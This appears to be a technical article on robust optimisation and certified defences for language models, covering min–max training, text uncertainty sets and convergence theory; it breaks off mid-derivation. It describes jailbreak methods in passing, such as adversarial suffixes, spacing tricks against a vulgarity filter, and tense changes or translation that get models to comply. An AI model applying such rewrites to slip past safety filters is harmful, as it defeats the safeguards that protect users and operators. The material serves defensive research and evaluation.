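# Robust optimisation and what it proves about defences for language models

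## Worst-case training and the kinds of guarantee it can give

Robust optimisation is a method for making decisions under uncertainty. The user defines a set of possible conditions, then looks for the decision whose worst outcome across that set is best. Operations researchers developed the method for problems such as designing structures that must carry unpredictable loads. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to models that face an opponent who alters the input to cause an error.

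Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and many content filters, face opponents of this kind. Developers mostly judge a defence by attacking it and counting the failures. Robust optimisation can replace some of those tests with proofs, though the proofs differ considerably in what they establish.

### Adversarial text and failed attacks

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often only slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In text, the alteration may be an odd spelling or a few extra words. The tutorial slides *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) give the example of a language model that must answer yes or no to whether a sentence is vulgar. The attacker puts a space in the middle of the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end, but a human reader can still see that the sentence is vulgar.

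Models that generate text have a similar weakness. An attacker can get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse by appending an adversarial suffix, a string chosen to change the model's behaviour. This is one form of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

An empirical defence is one supported by the failure of the attacks tried against it. This evidence is weak because an attack is a search, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that succeeded in 88% of attempts on a defended model. Against the same defended model, the attack succeeded in only 9% of attempts when it did not check that the text was split into tokens (the word fragments the model reads) in the same way during the search and in the final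 test. An evaluator who had only this faulty version would have estimated the defence's robustness at about 91%.

A model's uncertainty set is the stated collection of altered inputs against which it must hold up. Its worst-case robustness is the share of test inputs that it handles correctly whichever member of the set it receives. Each successful attack removes an input from that share, so the share of inputs on which attacks fail is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, which a stronger attack could lower. A certificate is a proof that no input in the uncertainty set changes a given model's decision on a given input, so the share of inputs with a certificate for the correct decision is a lower bound.

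Suppose an attack breaks a safety detector on 30 of 100 harmful prompts, and the detector is certified robust on another 45. Its true worst-case robustness on these prompts then lies between 45% and 70%, with 25 prompts undecided. Failing to certify those 25 is not evidence that the detector is vulnerable on them, since the proof technique may be too crude.

Chen and colleagues frame certification in terms of the model's score. The decision at an input x has a certificate out to distance d if the lowest score the model gives to any input within d of x still reaches the decision threshold. The certified radius is the largest distance that a certificate covers.

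Worst-case robustness is a strict standard, because a model can fail it on an adversarial input that no attacker with limited time and limited access to the model would ever find. Chen and colleagues therefore treat worst-case robustness as a lower bound on a model's robustness against practical attackers. A defence that does badly by this standard may still be worth deploying.

### The min–max objective

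Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters to make its average error small on the data as they come. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a different objective, in which an adversary gets to alter each input first. In notation that suits text, it is:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in U(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input with its correct label, such as a prompt and the verdict "harmful", and E is the average over the distribution of such pairs. U(x) is the uncertainty set around x, which normally includes x itself. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output on the altered input x′ gets further from y.

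The inner maximisation holds θ fixed and searches U(x) for the input with the highest loss, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to make the average of these highest losses as small as possible. If U(x) contains only x, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues worked with images and wrote the altered input as x + δ, where δ is a small change to the pixel values. Words cannot be altered by adding a small number, so the formula here uses the more general x′.

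The quantity inside the outer minimisation is the robust risk. It is called the population robust risk when the average is over the true distribution, and the empirical robust risk when the average is over the training examples, which are all that a developer has.

A low robust risk limits the share of inputs that an attacker could break. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A classifier that picks a wrong label has given the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss over U(x) stays below 0.69, no member of U(x) can produce a wrong label. Because the robust risk is the average of this highest loss over inputs, the share that an attacker could break is at most the robust risk divided by 0.69. A robust risk of 0.07 would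 cap that share at about 10%.

This reasoning holds only for the true inner maximum. If an attack algorithm reaches a loss of 0.2 on some prompt, the maximum is at least 0.2 and may be higher. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs found by approximate inner maximisation, so the quantity it lowers may be well below the true robust risk. Mądry and colleagues state that solving their formula would guarantee robustness, but that the inner problem is of a type one would expect to be intractable.

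### From bridges to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of worst-case objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. In operations research, A. L. Soyster studied a very conservative version in a 1973 note, and work on robust optimisation grew rapidly from the late 1990s.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, considered problems whose data are known only to lie in some set, and required a solution to satisfy its constraints for every value in that set. One of their examples is a cantilever arm built of thin bars. The design that best carried the planned load was, by their measure, more than 3,000 times less stiff under a stray force one tenth as large. A design chosen for the worst case was about 0.2% less stiff under the planned load and remained almost as stiff under any stray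 force of that size. The parallel with adversarial inputs is fairly direct, because optimising for the expected case alone had left the first design weak against a small force in an unplanned direction.

At about the same time, El Ghaoui and Lebret minimised the worst-case error of a least-squares fit when the data may be off by a bounded amount (*Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, 1997). They showed that the method can be interpreted as a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large coefficients. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, the three pioneers of the field, later wrote its reference book, *Robust Optimization* (2009). By then a large literature had developed around two features of the approach.

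Robust optimisation represents uncertainty as a set, with no probabilities attached. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, contrast this with stochastic optimisation, which starts from a probability distribution over the unknowns. A set describes an attacker more naturally, because an attacker does not pick prompts at random. The field is also constantly concerned with computation. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the robust version of an easy problem may be hard. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had found that linear programs remain efficiently solvable when the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid. For semidefinite programs, a broader class of convex problem, a general ellipsoid makes the robust version NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known or expected. The successes came from pairing convex problems with well-chosen sets, but neural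 networks lack that convexity.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, brought the method to a widely used classifier, with spam senders who rewrite their messages among the motivating cases. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, given by a weight vector w and an offset b. Its training minimises

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

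where the sum runs over the training examples and penalises those on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. Statisticians had usually justified the term c‖w‖ as a brake on complexity. Xu and colleagues proved that minimising the whole expression is equivalent to minimising the worst-case value of the sum alone when an adversary may move the training examples by a total distance of c.

The equivalence requires that no flat boundary separates the two classes, so that at least one example is always misclassified. The adversary can then use the entire budget on that example and raise the sum by exactly c‖w‖, the most any allocation can achieve. The equivalence also requires the budget to be shared across the training set. Giving each of m examples its own budget of c would allow a total disturbance of mc, which Xu and colleagues regard as far too conservative. The min–max objective for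 neural networks, by contrast, gives every input its own budget, on the view that an attacker who writes one prompt is not constrained by what happened to the others.

Two papers from 2015 had already applied a version of the min–max objective to neural networks, approximating the inner maximisation with a single step. Mądry and colleagues replaced that step with an iterative search. They also showed that the min–max objective covers most earlier work, with attacks as attempts to solve the inner maximisation and adversarial training as an attempt to solve the whole problem.

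### A case with an exact solution

For a linear classifier nobody needs to search. The classifier computes w·x + b and decides by the sign. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the decision is correct. Let the attacker replace x by x + δ for any δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε, a set known as an ℓ2 ball. The replacement changes the margin by y(w·δ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this change is never lower than −ε‖w‖, and the attacker achieves that value by pointing δ straight against yw. Therefore:

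worst margin = clean margin − ε‖w‖

Suppose w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and an input has label +1 and margin 2. For ε = 0.3, the worst margin is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the decision has a certificate. For ε = 0.5, the worst margin is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the change δ = (−0.3, −0.4) flips the decision. The certified radius is 2/5 = 0.4.

A poorly chosen attack can make the same classifier look more robust than it is. If an attacker with ε = 0.5 tries δ = (0.4, −0.3), the input moves just as far, but the margin stays at exactly 2 because this δ is perpendicular to w.

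Any loss that falls as the margin rises is highest where the margin is lowest, so the inner maximisation drops out of the objective. The developer trains directly on the reduced margin, and with the usual convex losses the problem stays easy to solve. The formula depends on the shape of the attacker's set. If the attacker may move each coordinate independently by up to 0.3, the relevant size of w is |3| + |4| = 7 and the worst margin becomes −0.1. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a similar formula for regression, in which the worst-case squared error of a linear prediction is found by adding ε times the matching norm of the coefficients to the ordinary absolute error and squaring the sum.

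A deep network has no such formula because it has no single w. It alternates linear steps with nonlinear ones, so its slope changes from point to point, and the most damaging direction at x may do little harm a short distance away. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. While every unit stays on the same side of zero, such a network is linear and the calculation above applies. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and the attacker's ball may cross many of them. Exact verification of modern networks remains hard to scale for reasons like this.

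Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima of the loss around their images, with similar heights. This is encouraging for training, but the researchers conceded that an isolated and much higher maximum could exist. With text, one could in principle try every member of a finite uncertainty set, but a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁹⁰ strings.

### Claims that go by the name of guarantee

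Researchers cannot solve the exact problem for deep networks, so they prove other kinds of results, at least five of which are called "guarantees". These are easy to confuse, and they do not imply one another. For example, a training run can converge perfectly on the losses that a weak attack finds and still leave every input without a certificate.

- A certificate for one input proves that no member of U(x) changes one trained model's decision on x.
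- A bound over nearby distributions caps the model's average loss under every data distribution close to a reference distribution, and so leaves room for failure on a particular prompt.
- A convergence result shows that a training procedure approaches a solution, sometimes only a local one, of the problem it works on, however high the remaining loss.
- A generalisation bound limits the loss on unseen data in terms of the loss on the training data, as Xu and colleagues did for support vector machines by treating test examples as disturbed copies of training examples.
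- A theorem about a simplified model, such as the error bounds of Stefansson and colleagues for linear regression, describes a system simple enough to analyse and needs a further argument before it applies to a deployed language model.

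## Sets of text changes a guarantee can cover

A certificate covers only the members of its uncertainty set. For images, researchers usually choose a ball of small changes to the pixel values. Text has no equally obvious choice, because an attacker may swap a word, misspell it, move it or add a paragraph. Researchers have defined sets for most of these changes, and the sets differ greatly in size and in how well they match what an attacker can do.

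### Sets of altered texts

A text is a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is a word, a token or a character, depending on the set. S(x, i) is the list of words permitted at position i, including xᵢ. E(xᵢ) is the embedding of xᵢ, the vector of real numbers a model uses to represent it. The sizes below are for a text of 100 units and a vocabulary of 32,000, except in the edit-distance row, which assumes a vocabulary of 27 characters.

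| Uncertainty set | Members | Example size |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | x′ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every i | 6¹⁰⁰, about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷, with five substitutes per word |
| ℓ0 distance | Same length as x, with x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ in at most d positions | about 5 × 10¹² for d = 2 |
| Edit (Levenshtein) distance | At most k replacements, insertions and deletions turn x into x′ | about 5,300 for k = 1 |
| Insertion | x with at most m new words, placed anywhere | about 3.2 million for m = 1 |
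| Deletion | x with at most m words removed | at most 5,051 for m = 2 |
| Reordering | The words of x in another permitted order | 100!, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, if every order counts |
| Suffix | x followed by at most m tokens | about 10⁹⁰ for m = 20 |
| Embedding ball | Vectors E(xᵢ) + δᵢ, with the length of each δᵢ at most ε | infinite |
| Convex hull | At each i, any weighted average of the embeddings of the words in S(x, i) | infinite |

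The substitution set grows quickly because the choices at each position multiply. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used film reviews from IMDB, where the median review had 10³¹ permitted versions and the largest had 10²⁷¹. They drew each word's substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to discard substitutes that made the sentence much less likely. An earlier attack had recomputed the permitted substitutes after every replacement. Jia and colleagues objected that this made the set hard to define, since one change could permit or forbid another.

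The ℓ0 set lets any token replace any other, so it needs no list of permitted substitutions. The ℓ0 distance, or Hamming distance, is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives budgets of one to five substituted tokens for this distance and one to ten operations for edit distance.

Edit distance also allows the length to change. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count characters, so a space typed into the middle of a swear word is one edit. The strings "abcdef" and "bcdefg" differ in all six positions, but deleting the "a" and adding a "g" at the end turns the first into the second in two edits. A radius in characters does not convert into a radius in tokens, because one extra space can make the tokeniser split the surrounding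 text differently.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) defines insertion, deletion and reordering as separate operations, derives a guarantee for each, and reports that the insertion guarantee can also be applied to the other operations. An ℓ0 set is a poor substitute for a deletion set because deleting the first word of a text shifts every later word by one position, which counts as a change at almost every position.

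Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, define the set of suffix attacks as all strings of exactly m tokens appended to the prompt. Chen and colleagues argue that a guarantee should hold for every length up to the limit. They give the example of a defence that deletes the last two tokens of its input. It is robust to every two-token suffix, but a one-token suffix makes it delete a token of the real prompt as well.

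### When an embedding guarantee covers text

Searching over strings is slow. Embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a search over them can follow the slope of the loss. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) therefore trains a language model on perturbed embeddings instead of altered text. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker move the embedding of every token in the prompt by up to ε. The resulting vectors generally match no token in the vocabulary, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, so a user could not enter them as text.

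A proof about vectors can still cover text. Let T be a set of permitted texts and B a set of embedding sequences. If B contains the embeddings of every text in T, the highest loss over T cannot exceed the highest loss over B, so a certificate for B is also a certificate for T. Jia and colleagues use this argument because they cannot enumerate 10³¹ reviews. If some permitted text has embeddings outside B, the certificate does not cover that text, which an attacker can still use.

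A ball of radius ε around each E(xᵢ) covers every permitted replacement only if E(w) is within ε of E(xᵢ) for every position i and every word w in S(x, i). The radius must therefore be at least the distance to the farthest permitted replacement, and a ball that large also contains many points that are not word embeddings. The convex hull of the permitted words' embeddings fits them more closely.

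Suppose a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its two permitted substitutes have (2, 1) and (1, 2). A model scores the point (u, v) as 3.1 − u − v, and a positive score means the correct decision. The three words score 3.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so no permitted replacement changes the decision.

- The hull is the triangle with the three words at its corners. Its lowest score is 0.1, so the decision has a certificate.
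- The smallest ball around the original word that contains both substitutes has radius √5, about 2.24. Its lowest score is about −0.06, so the proof fails.
- The smallest upright box around the three words has a corner at (2, 2), which scores −0.9, so the proof fails again.

If the score is linear, using the hull doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the lowest score is always at a corner, and each corner is a real word. A deep network may score lower somewhere between the corners than at any real word. Jia and colleagues nevertheless use boxes, which are even looser than hulls but much easier to propagate through a network.

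Enclosing the permitted texts in a box works only while the lists are short. Abad Rocamora and colleagues considered an attacker who may replace up to a fixed number of characters, each with any other character. Since the replacements could fall anywhere, the box must be wide enough at every position to hold the whole alphabet. It then contains every text of that length, including those with every character changed, and no useful classifier gives all of them the same answer.

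*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) observes that replacing a token changes one position, whereas a small embedding ball lets every position move at once. The ball therefore allows changes at more positions than an ℓ0 set does, but the change at each position must be much smaller. In general neither set contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not transfer to the other.

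A ball around n vectors contains only sequences of n vectors, so it also cannot contain the prompt with a suffix added, although CAT is meant to stop suffix attacks, among other attacks. A developer could pad the prompt with filler tokens and treat a suffix as a replacement for the filler, but the ball around each filler token would then have to reach every token in the vocabulary.

### How far apart the tokens are

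Measuring the distances between tokens shows whether a ball contains any other text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate (the ℓ∞ distance). The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The paper's analysis uses a radius of 0.001, a thirtieth of the smallest distance, so a ball around one token contains no other token. Its stated target is continuous perturbations, and word substitution is outside its scope.

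*Bounded Reachability &amp; Jailbreak Detection* reaches a similar result for a toy classifier with a radius of 0.0001, well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. The paper concludes that its radius does not cover even typing errors.

CAT uses larger radii than these. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with a Euclidean radius of ε = 0.05. If this is an absolute length, we can compare it with the distances between tokens in BERT-tiny. For nine tenths of BERT-tiny's tokens, the nearest neighbour is at least 0.072 away in ℓ∞ distance. Euclidean distance is never smaller than ℓ∞ distance, so a Euclidean ball of radius 0.05 around any of those tokens would contain no other token. The comparison is rough because models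 differ in the scale of their embeddings.

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by setting ε relative to the average magnitude of a model's token embeddings, with values from 0.05 to 0.1. This leaves little room for text changes. If a token's embedding has average length, another embedding, even a synonym's, can lie inside the ball around it only if the angle between the two vectors is under 3 degrees for ε = 0.05, or under 6 degrees for ε = 0.1.

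If the balls around a prompt's tokens contain no other token, the only text in the uncertainty set is the prompt itself. A certificate over the set then proves no more about text than running the model once on that prompt would. It does protect against an attacker who can feed vectors directly into the model, as someone with the weights can. But *SecPO* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), considers attackers who can supply only text.

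Training on such a ball may still help against real text. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it did, but *SecPO* found no gain. Six versions of embedding-space training left attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for the same kind of training on fixed text. Where the ball contains no text besides the original, any benefit must come from how the trained model behaves outside the ball.

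### Members that should change the answer

A set can also be too large, because it can include changes that alter the correct label. Inserting "never" into "I would watch it again" turns a positive review into a negative one. If a classifier is certified to label the original positive under any one-word insertion, it will wrongly label the new sentence positive too. In general, a certificate for the correct decision at x guarantees an error at every member of U(x) whose correct label is different. A large certified radius therefore does not show that a classifier is accurate, since one that labels every text positive has an unlimited radius.

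The substitution lists are meant to avoid this fault. Human judges had found that adversarial texts built from very similar lists mostly kept their original label. But those judges saw only a sample of texts that an attack had produced, and nobody can read 10³¹ versions of a review to check that each one keeps its meaning.

Chen and colleagues estimated how many token replacements a harmful request can undergo before it may lose its harmful meaning. For each of 50 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, they marked the smallest group of tokens whose removal would take away that meaning. If the group has K tokens, the meaning is certain to survive only up to K − 1 replacements. The average of K − 1 was 2.12. The researchers made the single set of annotations themselves, but the result suggests that an ℓ0 set of radius 4 around a typical AdvBench prompt contains harmless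 texts.

One of their detectors had an average certified radius of 2.76 on these prompts, above 2.12. A larger radius therefore has a drawback: on at least some prompts, the detector is guaranteed to keep flagging texts that, according to the researchers' own annotation, no longer ask for anything harmful.

Adding a suffix can also change whether a reader would judge a text harmful. Chen and colleagues append "Do not answer this" to a request for bomb-making instructions, after which a reader could reasonably regard the whole text as benign. A detector certified to flag the request with any suffix of that length must still flag it. Some operators would accept this, since the text still mentions bomb-making and a false alarm does them little harm. But the guarantee requires the detector to flag such texts whatever the operator's policy is.

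### Safe output whatever the prompt means

One definition of robustness for models that generate text does not require the prompt to keep its meaning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this definition with one that does. Let f(x) be the model's output, and let h equal 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others.

- Label invariance: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in U(x).
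- Output safety: h(f(x′)) = 0 for every x′ in U(x).

Under output safety, a prompt matters only if it could trigger an unsafe output. The suffix "Do not answer this" is no longer a problem, because refusing, changing the subject and explaining why bombs are dangerous are all safe responses.

The second definition, output safety, also allows much larger sets. Hu and colleagues set the radius of their embedding ball to infinity during training and limited the attack only by its number of steps, mainly to avoid tuning another setting. An infinite ball makes sense under output safety, which then requires that no input of a given length produce harmful content, but not under label invariance, which would require the same answer to every prompt of that length. The infinite ball satisfies the inclusion condition for every replacement of tokens, but a search of limited length explores very little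 of it, so training on it proves nothing about the inputs the search did not reach.

Computing h for output safety requires a judge, and any guarantee holds only for harm as the judge defines it. A judge given only the output will miss some cases. For example, "Yes, that would work" is harmless in reply to a question about a cake recipe but may be harmful in reply to one about a poison. Chen and colleagues describe a certificate for output safety in which the probability of an output the judge classifies as safe must stay above a threshold. They expect this certificate to be difficult to obtain in practice, and they certify safety detectors instead.

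A model that refuses every request satisfies the definition of output safety. The definition therefore needs a separate test of usefulness, just as a certified radius needs a test of accuracy on ordinary text. Xhonneux and colleagues included 40 harmless requests phrased in the same style as the harmful ones, to detect models that had merely learned to refuse that style.

### Rewrites and conversations outside the sets

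None of the sets in the table covers every way to word the same request. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may refuse an elaborate optimised attack and yet comply when somebody translates the request or puts it in the past tense. They regard this mainly as a gap in the training data. The uncertainty sets also have a gap here, which differs for each kind of rewrite.

Changing the tense of a request can take as few as two word replacements, as when "How do I pick a lock?" becomes "How did people pick a lock?" If each word is one token, an ℓ0 set of radius 2 contains the new version. A list of synonyms does not, and an embedding ball of the sizes above almost certainly does not. Translation replaces nearly every token and usually changes the length, so it falls outside any set small enough to certify. Paraphrase falls somewhere between a tense change and translation. Zhang and colleagues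 leave sentence-level rewriting out of their guarantee, partly because they consider it hard for such attacks to preserve the original meaning.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests a set based on meaning, containing every text whose sentence vector is within a small cosine distance of the original's. For paraphrases, the range is 0.05 to 0.2. The sentence vector is an average of token embeddings, so the earlier faults return. If those embeddings do not depend on context, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical vectors. In a long text, adding one "not" barely changes the average. It is easy to test whether a text belongs to this set, but the set has no simple shape over which to compute a worst case.

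Every set in the table starts from one fixed text, but in a conversation the attacker writes each message after reading the model's last reply. Changing one word of an early message may change the reply and everything after it. To cover this, a set would have to contain the attacker's strategies, meaning rules for what to write after each possible reply. Chen and colleagues list other attacks that their certificates don't cover, including insertions, deletions and the long, natural-looking jailbreaks that people write by hand.

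Narrow sets are useful because they make the guarantee definite. If someone later breaks a certified model, they must have used a text outside the set, and anyone can confirm this by counting the replaced tokens. Empirical defences cannot be checked this way. Attackers can still use texts outside the set, so the guarantee is most useful where they are likely to make only small changes, as with spam or abusive posts that have to remain readable.

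A certificate is also useful to an operator, who never sees the original text. ℓ0 distance and edit distance are symmetric, so if x′ is within d of x, then x is within d of x′. Suppose a filter passes a message as harmless and has a certificate for that decision out to distance 2. The filter would then pass every text within distance 2 of the message, so an attacker cannot have produced the message by making up to two changes to a text the filter would have blocked.

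## Adversarial training as an approximate solution

The worst member of an uncertainty set changes whenever the parameters change, so minimising the robust risk requires finding it again at every training step. Adversarial training replaces this exact search with a short one that follows the slope of the loss. This makes training feasible but removes the guarantee that an exact search would give.

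### One training step

Mądry and colleagues search by projected gradient ascent, which the literature usually calls PGD, after the equivalent descent on the negative loss. For a training example (x, y), one step of adversarial training runs as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point of U(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.
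3. Move a distance α in each coordinate according to the sign of that gradient. If the new point lies outside U(x), go to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, and call the final point x̂.
5. Hold x̂ fixed, compute the gradient of L(θ, x̂, y) with respect to the parameters θ, and move θ a small distance against it.

Because x̂ is a member of U(x), its loss can't exceed the highest loss in the set:

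L(θ, x̂, y) ≤ max over x′ in U(x) of L(θ, x′, y)

The adversarial training loss is therefore at most the empirical robust risk, and a low value certifies nothing.

Suppose an attacker of a two-class classifier can set a single coordinate z anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.2 + 0.2z for z ≥ −0.5 and −1 − 2.2z below that. A search that follows the loss uphill from z = 0 moves right and stops at z = 1, where the loss is 0.4 and the classifier is still correct. At z = −1 the loss is 1.2, and the classifier gets the input wrong.

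Random restarts help here because every start below −0.5 leads to the higher peak. Ten random starts would all miss it only about 6% of the time. But with many coordinates, the region that leads to the highest peak may be a tiny part of the set. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times around each of several images and found no outlying peak. If only a billionth of the starting points led to such a peak, 100,000 restarts would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

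Training can also lower the loss at x̂ by making the search worse. A rugged loss surface sends successive steps in conflicting directions, so the search ends at an input with low loss and the model looks robust. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of one variant of adversarial training, treats poor convergence in the search as a sign of this ruggedness.

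### Why a finished search is still not a proof

A developer can at least check whether the search has stopped too early. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a criterion for this:

c(x̂) = max over x′ in U(x) of (x′ − x̂)·∇L(θ, x̂, y)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. The criterion measures how much the loss could still rise within U(x) if the gradient were the same throughout the set as at x̂. It equals zero if the gradient vanishes, or if x̂ lies on the boundary and the gradient points straight out of the set. In the one-coordinate example, c falls from 0.2 at the starting point to 0 at z = 1, where the search stops without finding the loss of 1.2 at the other end.

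For networks of ReLU units, no efficient method can find the true maximum in every case unless P = NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that a closely related verification problem is NP-complete. A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. This is a standard NP-complete problem. Give each variable v an input coordinate between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and build a network that computes:

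Σ min(1, sum of the clause's terms) − Σ min(v, 1 − v)

The first sum runs over clauses, with "not C" counting as 1 − C, and the second runs over variables. ReLU units can compute both minima, since min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s) and min(v, 1 − v) = v − ReLU(2v − 1). The output equals the number of clauses only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true term. Finding the maximum over this box would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

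This kind of hardness applies to the worst networks, and trained networks may be much easier to search. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that they are, at least for images. But a developer cannot tell from the search itself whether a particular network is an easy case.

### Danskin's theorem and the parameter update

The fifth step holds x̂ fixed while it changes θ, although the worst input also moves when θ moves. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, shows when this is legitimate. Write g(θ) for the highest loss over U(x). Suppose that U(x) is closed and bounded, and that the loss and its gradient in θ vary continuously. If x* is the only exact maximiser at θ, then

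∇g(θ) = ∇L(θ, x*, y),

where both gradients are with respect to θ. The movement of the worst input has no first-order effect, so the developer can ignore it.

Adversarial training uses x̂, the point its search finds, in place of the true worst-case point x*. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" because the search is not exact, and defends the method on its practical results. An inexact search can halt training. For example, if the loss is θx′², with θ positive and x′ between −1 and 1, a search that starts at x′ = 0 finds no slope and stays there. The gradient in θ is also zero at that point, so training does not change θ, although lowering θ would reduce the true worst-case loss, which is θ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of the same failure, in which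 a wrong point gives a zero direction.

Several inputs may also tie for the highest loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the theorem for this case, assuming a loss that is convex in the parameters. The function g then has a set of subgradients, which generalise the gradient to points where g has a kink. These are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied inputs. The gradient at any one tied input is therefore a subgradient, but a step against it may not lower g, because a direction lowers g only if it lowers the loss at every tied input.

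Suppose two altered versions of a prompt tie for worst at the origin of a two-parameter model (a, b). Their losses, leaving out a shared constant, are f₁ = 2a + b and f₂ = −a + b. For any step size t > 0:

| Move from the origin | f₁ | f₂ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2t, −t), against the gradient of f₁ | −5t | t | t |
| (t, −t), against the gradient of f₂ | t | −2t | t |
| (0, −t) | −t | −t | −t |

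Training on either version alone raises the worst-case loss, whatever the step size, while the direction (0, −1) lowers both losses.

Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a solution of the inner maximisation gives a descent direction. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. Their alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, combines the gradients at several adversarial inputs. In the example above, the shortest weighted average of (2, 1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 1), with a third of the weight on f₁ and two thirds on f₂. Its negative points in the good direction. The set of tied inputs may be infinite, so in practice the method uses a finite sample of them, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in an adaptation for text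 models.

How much harm ties do in practice is less clear. After the bad step to (−2t, −t), an exact search would return the second version, and a step against f₂ would lead to (−t, −2t), where the worst-case loss is −t, so two ordinary steps achieve what one combined step does. For convex losses, subgradient methods converge if the steps shrink suitably, even though a single step may raise the loss. Latorre and colleagues concede that ordinary PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and that current theory cannot explain this.

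Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If f₂ starts 0.01 below f₁, the maximiser is unique and the theorem gives the correct gradient, but any step with t above 0.01 still raises the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks of similar height, which suggests that near-ties are common.

### What the convergence theorems assume

The early convergence theorems avoid these problems in two ways. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* assumes a well-behaved inner problem. The loss must be smooth in both the parameters and the input, the noise in the training gradients must have bounded variance, and the loss must be strongly concave over each uncertainty set. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount μ, so it can have only one peak.

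Under strong concavity, if c(x̂) is at most δ, the squared distance from x̂ to the true maximiser is at most δ/μ. If the parameter gradient also changes by at most K per unit of movement in the input, the error in the update is at most K√(δ/μ). Gradient descent with errors of that size approaches a point where the gradient of the empirical robust risk is correspondingly small. A more accurate inner search therefore leads to a point with a smaller gradient, but the robust risk there may still be high.

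The strong-concavity assumption conflicts with the many separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues observed. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness assumption, because their slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) relies on width instead. It considers the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a randomly initialised network is so wide that its parameters barely move during training. The loss is then nearly convex in the parameters for each fixed input. Let θₜ be the parameters at step t, x̂ₜ the input the search finds, and θ* any nearby setting of the parameters. Online learning theory gives a chain of two inequalities:

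average of L(θₜ, x̂ₜ) ≤ average of L(θ*, x̂ₜ) + r ≤ average of max L(θ*, x′) + r

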